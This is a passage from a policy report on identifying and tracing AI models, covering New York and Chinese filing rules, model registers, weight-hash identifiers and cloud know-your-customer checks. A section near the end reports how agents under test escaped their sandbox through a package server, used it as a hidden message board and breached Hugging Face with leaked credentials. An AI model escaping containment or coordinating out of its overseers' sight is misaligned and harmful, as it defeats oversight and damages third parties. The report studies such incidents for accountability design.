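Under-reporting is a concern here too, because each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memorandum recording how they classified each model and what they assumed about its compute. This memorandum would be the closest thing to a record of the run, but the act doesn't require companies to write one or send it to the state.

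The act treats modified models differently than the EU does. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On that wording, a company that heavily retrains somebody else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own compute passes 10^26 operations. Under the EU's one-third rule, the threshold can be much lower. For example, a company modifying a model that originally took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take on the EU duties at 4 × 10^25.

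After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information uncorrected. Over a year, that is $365,000, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The European Commission can fine a developer 3% of turnover. The Paypers reported that the state may take further action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

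Failing to register would probably hurt a company's reputation more than its finances, since anyone could see that its name was missing from the published list. Its competitors would also have a reason to complain, because registered developers pay DIGIT's running costs in proportional shares, and each absent company raises the others' bills.

### Other filings in New York

Companies that register must also file or publish several other documents, which give more detail about their models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to include the amount of compute,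 the training dates or the earlier models the developer built on, so it shows that a model exists but gives almost none of its lineage.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened, while California allows 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act specifies four items for the reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The list omits the model's name, though a developer would presumably give it in the description.

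Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could alert the state to a powerful model before the public hears of it, but the state can't reliably identify the model from them because they needn't list each internal model.

### Who checks the statements

California and New York both rely on what developers tell them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this as a starting point in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to put SB 53 into practice. They argue that companies have much of the expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the ability to verify companies' claims.

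Verification is less developed. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They say the state also has to decide which companies the law should cover. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

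Most of the claims the report wants governments to verify are about risks and the safety practices meant to control them. Checking those claims matters more for public safety than getting an exact compute figure, but it won't reveal an undeclared training run.

New York is building some of this capacity. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. If a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But none of the routine filings requires a developer to hand over training logs or invoices from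 its compute provider.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements to California's but adds independent audits of compliance. An auditor inside the company could see records that an official reading a website can't. Whether that would help with tracing depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor checking that a company followed its safety framework might never need to add up its chip-hours, and would probably look only at the models the company had listed. If the audit also had to reconcile the company's total compute with its declared runs, it could uncover an undeclared run.

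### Should developers report before they train?

State laws mostly require reports at release, while the federal scheme would have required developers to report their plans. Early reporting has two advantages for tracing. It can cover a model that never reaches outside customers, for which neither state requires a release report. It also lets an authority collect evidence while the run is still under way. A few months later, the developer may have moved the chips to other jobs, and officials would have to rely on whatever logs it kept.

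An advance notice also commits the developer to a description of the run before it knows how the model will turn out. If the model later proved dangerous, the developer would find it harder to claim that the run had been small. This only works if the authority keeps the original notice and links later corrections to it. Plans can change for legitimate reasons, as when a developer doubles the length of a run that is going well or abandons one that is going badly.

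The reporting burden seems a weak objection to the rule. The bureau estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of work for one person. Companies might well dispute the estimate, and more of them may exceed the thresholds now, but the paperwork would still cost little compared with a run of 10^26 operations.

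Confidentiality is a better argument against early reports. A file showing where the largest clusters are, who plans to train what and how each company guards its weights would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act would have barred publication unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defence. New York exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its freedom of information law, though DIGIT can share them with other government bodies. These rules limit lawful disclosure but don't protect the information from theft.

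The proposed federal rule gave the bureau advance notice of training runs but no power to delay or stop them. The bureau could have asked questions and prepared for a run, which has some value, but less than the term "advance notice" might suggest. The notice would be more useful if officials could compare it with records from the compute provider. Federal measures aimed at foreign cloud customers and the location of chips could eventually supply some of these records.

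The bureau's two-step design is a reasonable compromise. A developer could first file a short notice giving its legal identity, the planned start date, the expected compute and the name of the compute provider, then answer detailed questions once the authority had a reason to ask. If the authority gave the run a number at the first step, the developer could cite it in later answers and keep the most sensitive details in-house until an inspector came to see them.

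## Filing numbers and content codes in China

China already assigns filing numbers to AI services open to the public, and it requires the companies that run them to embed an identifying label in the files those services generate. A Chinese official starts with an app or a picture and works back towards a company, whereas the American proposal started with a planned training run.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads the system. The system began with rules for news feeds and search rankings, and it still deals mainly with what services show the public rather than how their models are trained.

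### How an algorithm gets its number

Since March 2022, some companies have had to file their algorithms with the regulator. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates the rules. The filing requirement applies to recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway opinion or get people to act together. "Recommendation" includes personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, systems that dispatch work, and tools that generate content.

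In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a law-firm guide to algorithm filing, 王 and 杨 advise companies to assume that the duty applies widely, warning that any service supplying information to the public might qualify. According to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules, separate provisions from January 2023 extended filing to "deep synthesis" services, which generate text, voices, images or video. Those provisions also cover companies that supply the technology, so a supplier can have its own entry even if users only see another company's brand.

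Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider must submit:

- its name
- the form of the service and its field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
- the text it proposes to make public

If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. A service can therefore run for 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before it has a number. The provider must then display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. The provider has 10 working days to report a change in the filed information, and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

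The display rule would be worth copying elsewhere, because anyone who sees the number can look up the provider without having to ask it.

The filing number is assigned to a service's algorithm, not to a particular set of weights. If a provider replaced its model with one from a new training run, the provider's name, the form of the service and the type of algorithm might all stay the same. The provider would probably have to revise its self-assessment, but the number the public sees might not change.

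### Filing and registration of generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services that meet the same public-opinion test to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, distinguishes two procedures. In a "large-model filing", the provincial internet office forwards the application to the CAC, which publishes the number. An app that calls a model already on file, through an API or otherwise, goes through a separate registration, which local offices handle.

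| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

All these figures come from the CAC. Cui (2025) reported the filings for the first two years in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave both totals for 2025 and the year's increase, and the 105 is calculated from these. The August figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures are from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

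ABC Color cautions that the totals don't show how many models or companies there are. A company can offer several services, and many apps can call the same model. Registrations are now growing faster than filings (224 new apps and 133 new services in September and October), so the link between each app and its model is becoming more important.

Local officials need to know which model an app calls to confirm that someone has already filed that model. Their records therefore presumably name each app's model, a link that the EU's database of high-risk systems lacks. An authority could use those records to list every registered app that depends on a model with a newly discovered fault.

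### The label inside a generated file

China's labelling rules, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), came into force on 1 September 2025. A provider must add an "implicit" label to a generated file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside the file. In many cases it must also add an "explicit" label that people can see or hear.

A national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the details. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that standards whose numbers begin with "GB" are mandatory and have almost the force of law. The height of a visible label's text on a picture must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, and an audio clip can carry the letters "AI" in Morse code. These labels show that AI was involved but don't have to identify whose AI it was.

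The metadata is more informative. The standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), specifies seven fields. The table gives example values for a hypothetical picture that Provider A generates for a user, who posts it on Platform B.

| Field | What it holds | When A generates the picture | After B publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if the platform suspects so | 1 | 1 |
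| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service's provider | Provider A | Provider A |
| ProduceID | That provider's unique number for the content | A-7731 | A-7731 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generating provider | A's signature | A's signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that spreads the content | Provider A | Platform B |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | A-7731 | B-2046 |
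| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Empty | B's signature |

When the provider first writes the label, it also enters its own details in the platform fields, so A appears twice in the third column. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content* describes a later guide that specifies where the fields go in image formats such as JPEG and PNG, so that software from different companies can find them.

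Provider A can enter either its name or a code. A code is better for tracing, since companies change their names and sometimes have similar ones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards issued rules for provider codes in March 2025.

China also has a national code for companies and other organisations, the unified social credit code, whose international counterpart is the Legal Entity Identifier. If a provider's code contained this number, an official could trace a file directly to a legal entity. This would require good records, but 朱, 赵 and colleagues (2025) report gaps in the database behind the national code and propose a statistical model to fill in the missing data. Such estimates may be adequate for assessing credit, but they would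 be a poor basis for deciding which company to hold responsible.

No central body issues the content numbers. *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that there is no globally recognised system for numbering individual pieces of content. Two providers could both use the number 7731, so an official has to read the number together with the provider's name or code.

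### Tracing the picture

Suppose the police find the invented picture in an advertisement for a fraudulent investment. They read the ContentProducer field, look up Provider A's filings and ask A about item A-7731. A searches its logs for the account that requested the picture, the time of the request and perhaps the model version. The police can also ask Platform B who posted item B-2046, then compare the two companies' separate records of the file.

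The standard allows only one metadata label per file, with room for one platform. If somebody downloads the picture from B and posts it on a third platform, the new platform's details presumably replace B's. The police would then see where the picture came from and where it was last published, but not the platforms in between.

There is also no field for the model, its version or the filing number of the service. If A runs several services, the police depend on A's logs to learn which one made the picture. The labelling measures require providers to keep logs for at least six months when they give users content without a visible label. Other laws may require longer storage, but an investigation that starts a year later might identify only A.

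The content is harder to trace if A's model runs inside another company's app. The standard's definition of a provider includes organisations that serve the public through APIs, so the label might name A or the app's owner. If it names the owner, the police would need the app's registration to find the model.

### When the metadata is gone

Metadata is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and copying a paragraph out of a chatbot leaves any file label behind.

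In these cases, the labelling measures require platforms to warn viewers. If the user declares that AI made the content, the platform says it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. The platform then adds its own name and number to the metadata, but it may not know which provider's service generated the content, so officials may have no provider to contact.

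Someone could also put A's name on a picture that another company's model made. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or hiding a label, and supplying tools for doing so, but the authorities still have to find the person responsible. The standard's optional ReservedCode1 field can help, because A may use it to store a digital signature. If A makes the signature with a secret key, a forger can't easily produce a valid one. A simple hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data, offers much less protection, since the forger can change the data and calculate a new hash. The same committee added a guide to protecting the metadata in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*.

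A watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself, can survive some changes that remove metadata. China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency*, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code on AI-generated content offer a way to check whether their own system made a piece of content, even after someone has stripped the metadata. Chinese platforms can also use detection software, such as the tool documented in Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0*, which looks for the implicit label and analyses the image for signs of synthesis. Such signs can show that AI probably made a picture, but they are much weaker evidence of which provider's AI made it.

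### Training runs and internal models

The 2022 rules don't require providers to file their training compute, training dates or hardware. A provider might describe in a self-assessment how it trained its model, but the rules don't require a figure in FLOP or an identifier for the run. If the model from the hypothetical 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP run reached Chinese users through a local app, the app could have a registration, the underlying service a filing number and every picture a label, without any of them identifying the run.

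The trigger for filing is also poorly suited to finding the largest models. It depends on a service's possible influence on the public, so a small chatbot can need a filing while a much larger model that a company uses only for its own research apparently doesn't. Registration applies to services for the public in China, and the labelling standard defines a provider as one that serves the public. Algorithm filing also comes after launch, long after training has ended.

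### What officials check

The 2022 rules require the regulator to issue a filing number if the papers are complete, which is a lower standard than confirming that they are true. Officials can carry out their own security assessments afterwards, demand technical help and data, and order corrections.

The regulator cancels a filing if the provider obtained it with false papers. In serious cases, the regulator can also suspend the service's updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is only about $14,000, so the suspension would hurt a large company more.

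A 2025 national standard sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note expressing doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and the speed at which companies replace their models.

Officials act against AI products and content as well as reviewing filings. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI led to action against more than 14,000 products and the removal of over six million pieces of illegal information. The February issue also lists a crackdown on false content spread without AI labels. The number of products is several times the number of entries on the generative AI registers, so the authorities are evidently looking beyond the companies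 that filed. But the campaign targeted unlawful products and content, and its totals don't show how often anyone checks whether a filing describes its algorithm correctly.

### Accountability and censorship

The stated aims of the 2022 rules are national security, the public interest, users' rights and "the Socialist core value view", and the rules tell providers to promote "mainstream value orientations". Huanqiu's *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, an expert commentary in the Chinese press, presents the labelling rules as a chain of responsibility. The provider labels content at its source, app stores review the service, platforms check the files, and users declare what they post. The app-store check is useful for tracing because a company other than the provider has to ask whether an app offers generative AI.

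Human rights groups object to the content controls that come with the system. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) criticises how political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems. This concern extends to labels, because the police could trace a satirical picture of an official to a user's account by the same steps they use for a fraudulent advertisement. A registry of training runs would carry less of this risk, since it would hold facts about companies and computers and wouldn't need to record what users create.

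Criticism from inside China has focused more on administrative law. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed, that the limits of what companies must file are unclear, and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for public disclosure. 刘 would treat filing as a factual record. That seems right for tracing, because a company could otherwise present its filing number as official approval of an algorithm that nobody had tested.

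China could add training information to these filings fairly easily. Beyond the items they list, the 2022 rules already require "other such information", which could arguably include a model identifier, the compute used and the training runs that produced the model. Covering models that never reach the public would probably take a new rule, triggered by compute instead of public influence.

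## Registers of models and identifiers for deployed systems

China's filing numbers belong to services, so a company can replace the model behind a service and keep the number. A register of models would attach the number to the model instead. McKernon and colleagues proposed a design for such a register in 2024.

### A national register of frontier models

Each country would run its own register inside a government agency, with entries in a format that other countries could use. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these tests:

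- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or if it demonstrably makes such a field easier to enter

McKernon and colleagues chose these example values to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation. The invented run would fall below all three general thresholds, with 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 trillion tokens and 400 billion active parameters.

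An entry would give the developer's legal name and business registration number, a unique name for each version of the model, and its size, compute, training data and general design. It would also describe the developer's security measures, test results and monitoring after release. The proposal leaves out the location of data centres, because a list of them would help spies and saboteurs, but includes the total capacity of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider that hosts the deployed model. That provider may not have supplied the machines used for training, so an authority that wanted a second compute figure would also have to ask who did.

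Developers would register just before public deployment. Earlier, they couldn't report test results or the compute used in fine-tuning, and many experimental models never leave the company. Other industries register sooner. US manufacturers must register a pesticide before they start making it, and nuclear facilities register from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before deployment, for example if it escapes control during testing. They think governments should eventually track models during development too.

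A developer can release dozens of versions of a model. GPT-3 started as eight models and had grown to at least fifty by the time of the proposal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a single entry cover several strengths of the same drug, and the model register would likewise group versions into families. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the best one in its family by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or some dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. A version released more than two years after its family was registered would need a new family. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

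The strictest rule that applied to any member of a family would apply to all of them, to discourage developers from putting everything into one family. The 20% rule should compare a new version's compute with that of the last version the developer fully described. If it used the version immediately before it instead, four successive increases of 19% would double the model's compute without a full submission.

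The proposal relies mainly on business customers for enforcement. They would face a fine if they used a qualifying model without checking that it was registered, much as US pharmacies must already check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Developers that failed to register could lose a percentage of their turnover. A public search page would list each registered model under a unique identifier, and the developer would receive a digital certificate to display, like the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites.

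McKernon and colleagues call this certificate a "stamp of approval", which is a poor description, since they also reject including licensing and mandatory safety standards in the register. A customer might think that somebody had tested the model. The customer also couldn't tell whether the model answering its requests was the registered one, because the identifier would belong to a database entry and have no technical connection to the weights.

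### Calculating an identifier from the weights

*AI Identification* (2026) proposes such a connection. It treats a model's weights as its fingerprint and calculates the identifier from them:

1. The developer writes all the weights to a file, in a fixed order and number format.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters.
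3. It puts its company code in front of this hash and hashes the combination. The result is the identifier that goes on the register.
4. It makes up a second, readable code for people to use.

In symbols, the first two hashes are:

H = SHA-256(weights)

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code followed by H)

The paper's example of a readable code is US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. It gives the country, owner, model family, version and date, followed by four characters derived from the hash and two that catch typing errors. The owner code has eight characters, too few for a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, so the register would need a table to link the two.

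SHA-256 cuts the file into 64-byte blocks and keeps a running 256-bit value. It mixes each block into this value in 64 rounds of shifting, combining and adding. The value after the last block is the hash. A block holds 32 weights in a 16-bit format, so the largest Llama 3.1 model would fill about 12.7 billion blocks.

Suppose somebody changes one of those weights from 0.5 to about 0.504, the next value that a common 16-bit format can hold. This flips one bit in one block. The rounds spread the difference until about half the bits of the running value have changed. Every later block is then mixed into a different value, so the final hash also differs. Similarly, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the standard text encoding, and their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Two different files could have the same hash, but the chance for any given pair is about 1 in 2^256.

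A hash can show whether two model files are identical, but not how much they differ. A trivially edited copy and a completely different model both produce "no match". Saving the same weights in another file format, or with fewer bits per weight, also changes the hash, so each developer would have to choose one export procedure and keep to it.

A thief could also change one weight in a stolen model so that its hash no longer matched the original's. *AI Identification* argues that the altered model would fail the registration check. The check would work on a cloud platform or in an app store that refuses unregistered models, but the thief could still run the model on private machines.

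Under the proposal, the developer never gives the authority the model's weights, so the authority couldn't recalculate the hash it records. A developer could therefore register one model and deploy another. To prevent this, the paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that you hold some data without revealing it. But it reports that current tools can handle at most about 10 to 50 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

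The paper's solution to this limit is hard to follow because it states that the proof would not recalculate the hash of all the weights, then specifies a check that does. If the proof only showed that the developer knew the hash, anyone who had obtained those 64 characters could pass. Officials who can access the weights, as the European Commission now can during an evaluation, could more simply compute the hash themselves, which would take negligible compute compared with training.

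An identifier based on a model's weights can't mark the start of a training run, because the weights are usually random numbers then and the first step of training replaces them. *AI Identification* proposes issuing an identifier for each stable set of weights, which may not exist until months later. An authority that wanted to follow a run from the beginning would have to assign it a number at the start and add the hashes of the resulting models afterwards.

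### Connecting one version to the next

Since any update changes the hash, the register needs another way to recognise a new version of a model it already knows. *AI Identification* suggests a similarity score called the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance. The software reads through a file and collects every short sequence that it hasn't yet collected. It then compares the collections from two files:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both collections ÷ sequences in either)

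For example, the text ABABAB gives the collection A, B, AB. The text ABABAC gives A, B, AB, AC. They share three of four sequences, so the distance is 0.25. Identical files have a distance of 0, and files with nothing in common have a distance of 1. A regulator would set a limit, and a developer whose updated model exceeded it would have to register again. The updated model is always compared with the registered version, which avoids the loophole in the 20% rule.

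There is little evidence that this would work for AI models. The paper cites earlier work in which the score detected differences between large files of other kinds, but it reports no experiments on weights and proposes no limit. It notes that changing the number format or compression can raise the score even if the model behaves much as before. Fine-tuning can also change nearly every weight slightly, and it isn't obvious that the score would still place the fine-tuned model closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Testing this on a few open models and their known descendants would be an easy first step.

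Other researchers try to recognise a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. An outsider could do this through an ordinary customer account, without seeing any weights. But the method gives only probabilities, and *AI Identification* warns that it may fail after fine-tuning, which is when a regulator would most need it.

A lineage record avoids the guesswork because the developer names the parent models when it registers a new one. In the invented example, the affiliate would enter the original model's identifier next to the new model's. If the entry also contained the parent's hash, the hash would reveal any later substitution of different weights for the parent.

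But the hash can't prove that the affiliate started from that parent or listed every parent. A company trying to stay below a threshold would have a reason to leave a parent out, and a similarity score could then at least give an inspector grounds to ask. *AI Identification* assumes that developers act in good faith, and concedes that regulators might otherwise need site visits.

### Agents, accounts and logs

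Once a company deploys a model, many copies can run at the same time for different customers. Some are agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by running code, logging in to websites and using other software. If an agent causes damage, the victim needs to know who was operating it, but can't find out from the model's identifier because every copy has the same one.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe several identifiers that companies could use for agents.

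| Identifier | What another system can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Which account is making the request | Whether somebody stole the key |
| Workload identity | Which running program is making the request | Who gave the program its task |
| Decentralised identifier | That the agent holds the secret key for this identity, with no central registry needed | Which company is behind it, unless someone has confirmed the link |
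| Agent card | The agent's declared abilities and login requirements | Whether the declaration is true |
| Delegation record | Which agent passed a task to which other agent | Whether the original user allowed it |

The last row matters because agents increasingly hand work to other agents, along with the credentials to do it. Kurtz and Krawiecka find that companies rarely verify these handovers cryptographically or decide who is accountable for them. If one handover in a chain of five agents is missing from the records, an investigator may be able to identify the agent that did the damage but not the person who started the job.

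The basic tools for tracing a request are already on sale. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, and compared them with the documentation of four platforms as it stood in May 2026. He rates authenticated accounts and request tracing as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades. All four platforms offer them in some form:

- Amazon's AWS Bedrock identifies each customer account and keeps audit logs.
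- Anthropic collects identity documents in certain circumstances.
- OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded.
- Google's Vertex AI offers audit logs and keeps abuse-monitoring data for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models.

The grade means that a commercial product exists, but it doesn't show that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari also tests each measure against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles, such as user or deployer. Accounts and request tracing are adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two, while the other six don't apply. None of the twenty measures is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which could falsify its own logs. If somebody runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may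 be no platform to keep a log.

Two of the platforms also sign some model output. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning so that its own system can later confirm that Claude wrote it. Google does the same and also signs tool calls, the instructions a model gives to other software. Ansari gives this signing the top grade too, but a second rater, who independently checked seven of the twenty measures, graded it one level lower.

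The lower grade seems fairer for tracing, because these signatures are for the provider's own use. A website that receives a suspicious request can't use them to find out which model sent it. The website would need a certificate that anyone could verify, covering the input, the weights and the output. Ansari places such certificates in a category that he expects to need roughly five to ten years of research.

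### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that the attackers got in through a malicious dataset and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but didn't know which model the agents ran on. The company thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026).

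The agents were OpenAI's. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out by exploiting Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July and says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

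*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August and traces the trouble back to 8 May, one day into a training run, when an agent found that it could save files on Artifactory. Other agents began to use the server as a message board, and on 26 May agents used it to reach the internet indirectly. OpenAI closed the gaps after the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, but the agents started a new message board four days later.

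| Delay | Length | Could an agent identifier have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the first internet access to OpenAI's response to the crash | 39 days | Probably not; OpenAI needed to notice what its agents were doing |
| From the end of the attack to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days | Probably not; Hugging Face first had to detect and examine the intrusion |
| From the disclosure to OpenAI's discovery | 4 days | Yes, if the identifier had reached Hugging Face |

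An identifier could have saved at most four days after the disclosure, and even that is doubtful. OpenAI had no reason to label the agents' internet traffic because it didn't expect them to have any. The agents also controlled their attack through public online services and many short-lived computing environments, so a label on OpenAI's own network might never have reached Hugging Face. A rule that agents must identify themselves works for agents that use ordinary connections under their operator's control, but these agents had broken out of their test environment and were breaking into someone else's systems.

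Account records could also have misled investigators, because the agents used credentials that other organisations had accidentally exposed. Tracing those accounts would have led first to another victim.

A credential that appeared in both sets of records finally connected the two companies. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face hadn't published the technical traces of the attack, so other companies couldn't easily check them against their own logs. A confidential channel for sharing such details with the main AI developers might have saved more time than an agent identifier.

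Identifiers were more useful for working out what had happened inside OpenAI. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risks, could follow individual agents by name. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that METR traced the new message board to an agent called PHASEONE10841. About 1,200 agents used the board, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. A single agent posted about a tenth of the assignments. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine showed work that led back to it. METR had to piece together afterwards the kind of delegation record that Kurtz and Krawiecka describe.

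Neither of the other identifiers in this section would have covered the whole incident. The research model behind most of the attack was for internal use, so the 2024 proposal wouldn't have required OpenAI to register it. The agents that started the first message board in May belonged to a model still in training, so its hash kept changing along with its weights. A number assigned to the training run when it began would have covered those agents.

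### The Medicare portal

The access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June 2026, but the Australian government did not receive the report until September, at least two months later. By comparison, four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery.

Such a gap can include both the time a company takes to discover what its agents did and the time it then takes to tell anyone. An identifier that the portal could read might have shortened the time to discovery, because the portal's staff could have contacted the company in June. As at Hugging Face, this assumes that the agents' traffic had a label, which is unlikely for agents that weren't meant to be online.

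A company that already knows about an incident needs a deadline for reporting it, like the 72 hours in New York's law, because an identifier does not make the company report.

Late notice can also make an identifier less useful. If an incident like this involved an ordinary customer's agent on OpenAI's platform, the default 30-day logs would have expired before September unless somebody had saved them. The government might then have an account number but no record of the account's activity.

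## Cloud providers as a second source on training runs

The notices and registers described so far depend mostly on what companies report about themselves. When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also has a record of the hours used, which it needs for billing. Researchers have proposed using these records to check training runs, and the US government has twice written rules that would partly do this.

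### Who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. The checks would apply above a set total number of operations, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. The government would revise this threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would collect information about customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile.

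Reporting only high-risk customers would be too narrow for tracing. A well-known developer with ordinary owners probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, so the government would have no provider report to compare with the developer's own. Tracing would require providers to report every customer above the threshold.

Each customer's file would also need a unique code for the legal entity, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, and the names of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. If the developer in the invented example rented chips through a subsidiary, the code would identify the subsidiary and the ownership record would link it to the developer.

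Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system can't rent machines. A compute threshold designed for training runs might not help much to prevent this, since a rogue system could do damage with far less compute.

*Governing Through the Cloud* compares compute providers to airlines, which governments require to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. As a record keeper, a provider would record how much compute each customer used, and investigators could consult those records when they suspected that a developer had failed to report a run. As a verifier, it would check its customers' identities and whether they had made the reports the law required. Verification is more useful against undeclared runs because it doesn't depend on someone already suspecting the developer.

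Egan and Heim also propose that providers protect the models on their machines and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules. They see an advantage in controlling rented compute rather than chip sales, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

Cloud providers could also help with the timing problem in the EU's rules. Renting 20,000 chips requires a contract, and if the provider had to report the reservation at signing, the authority would have a dated record independent of the developer. That would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it hadn't expected such a large run.

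### What the bill shows

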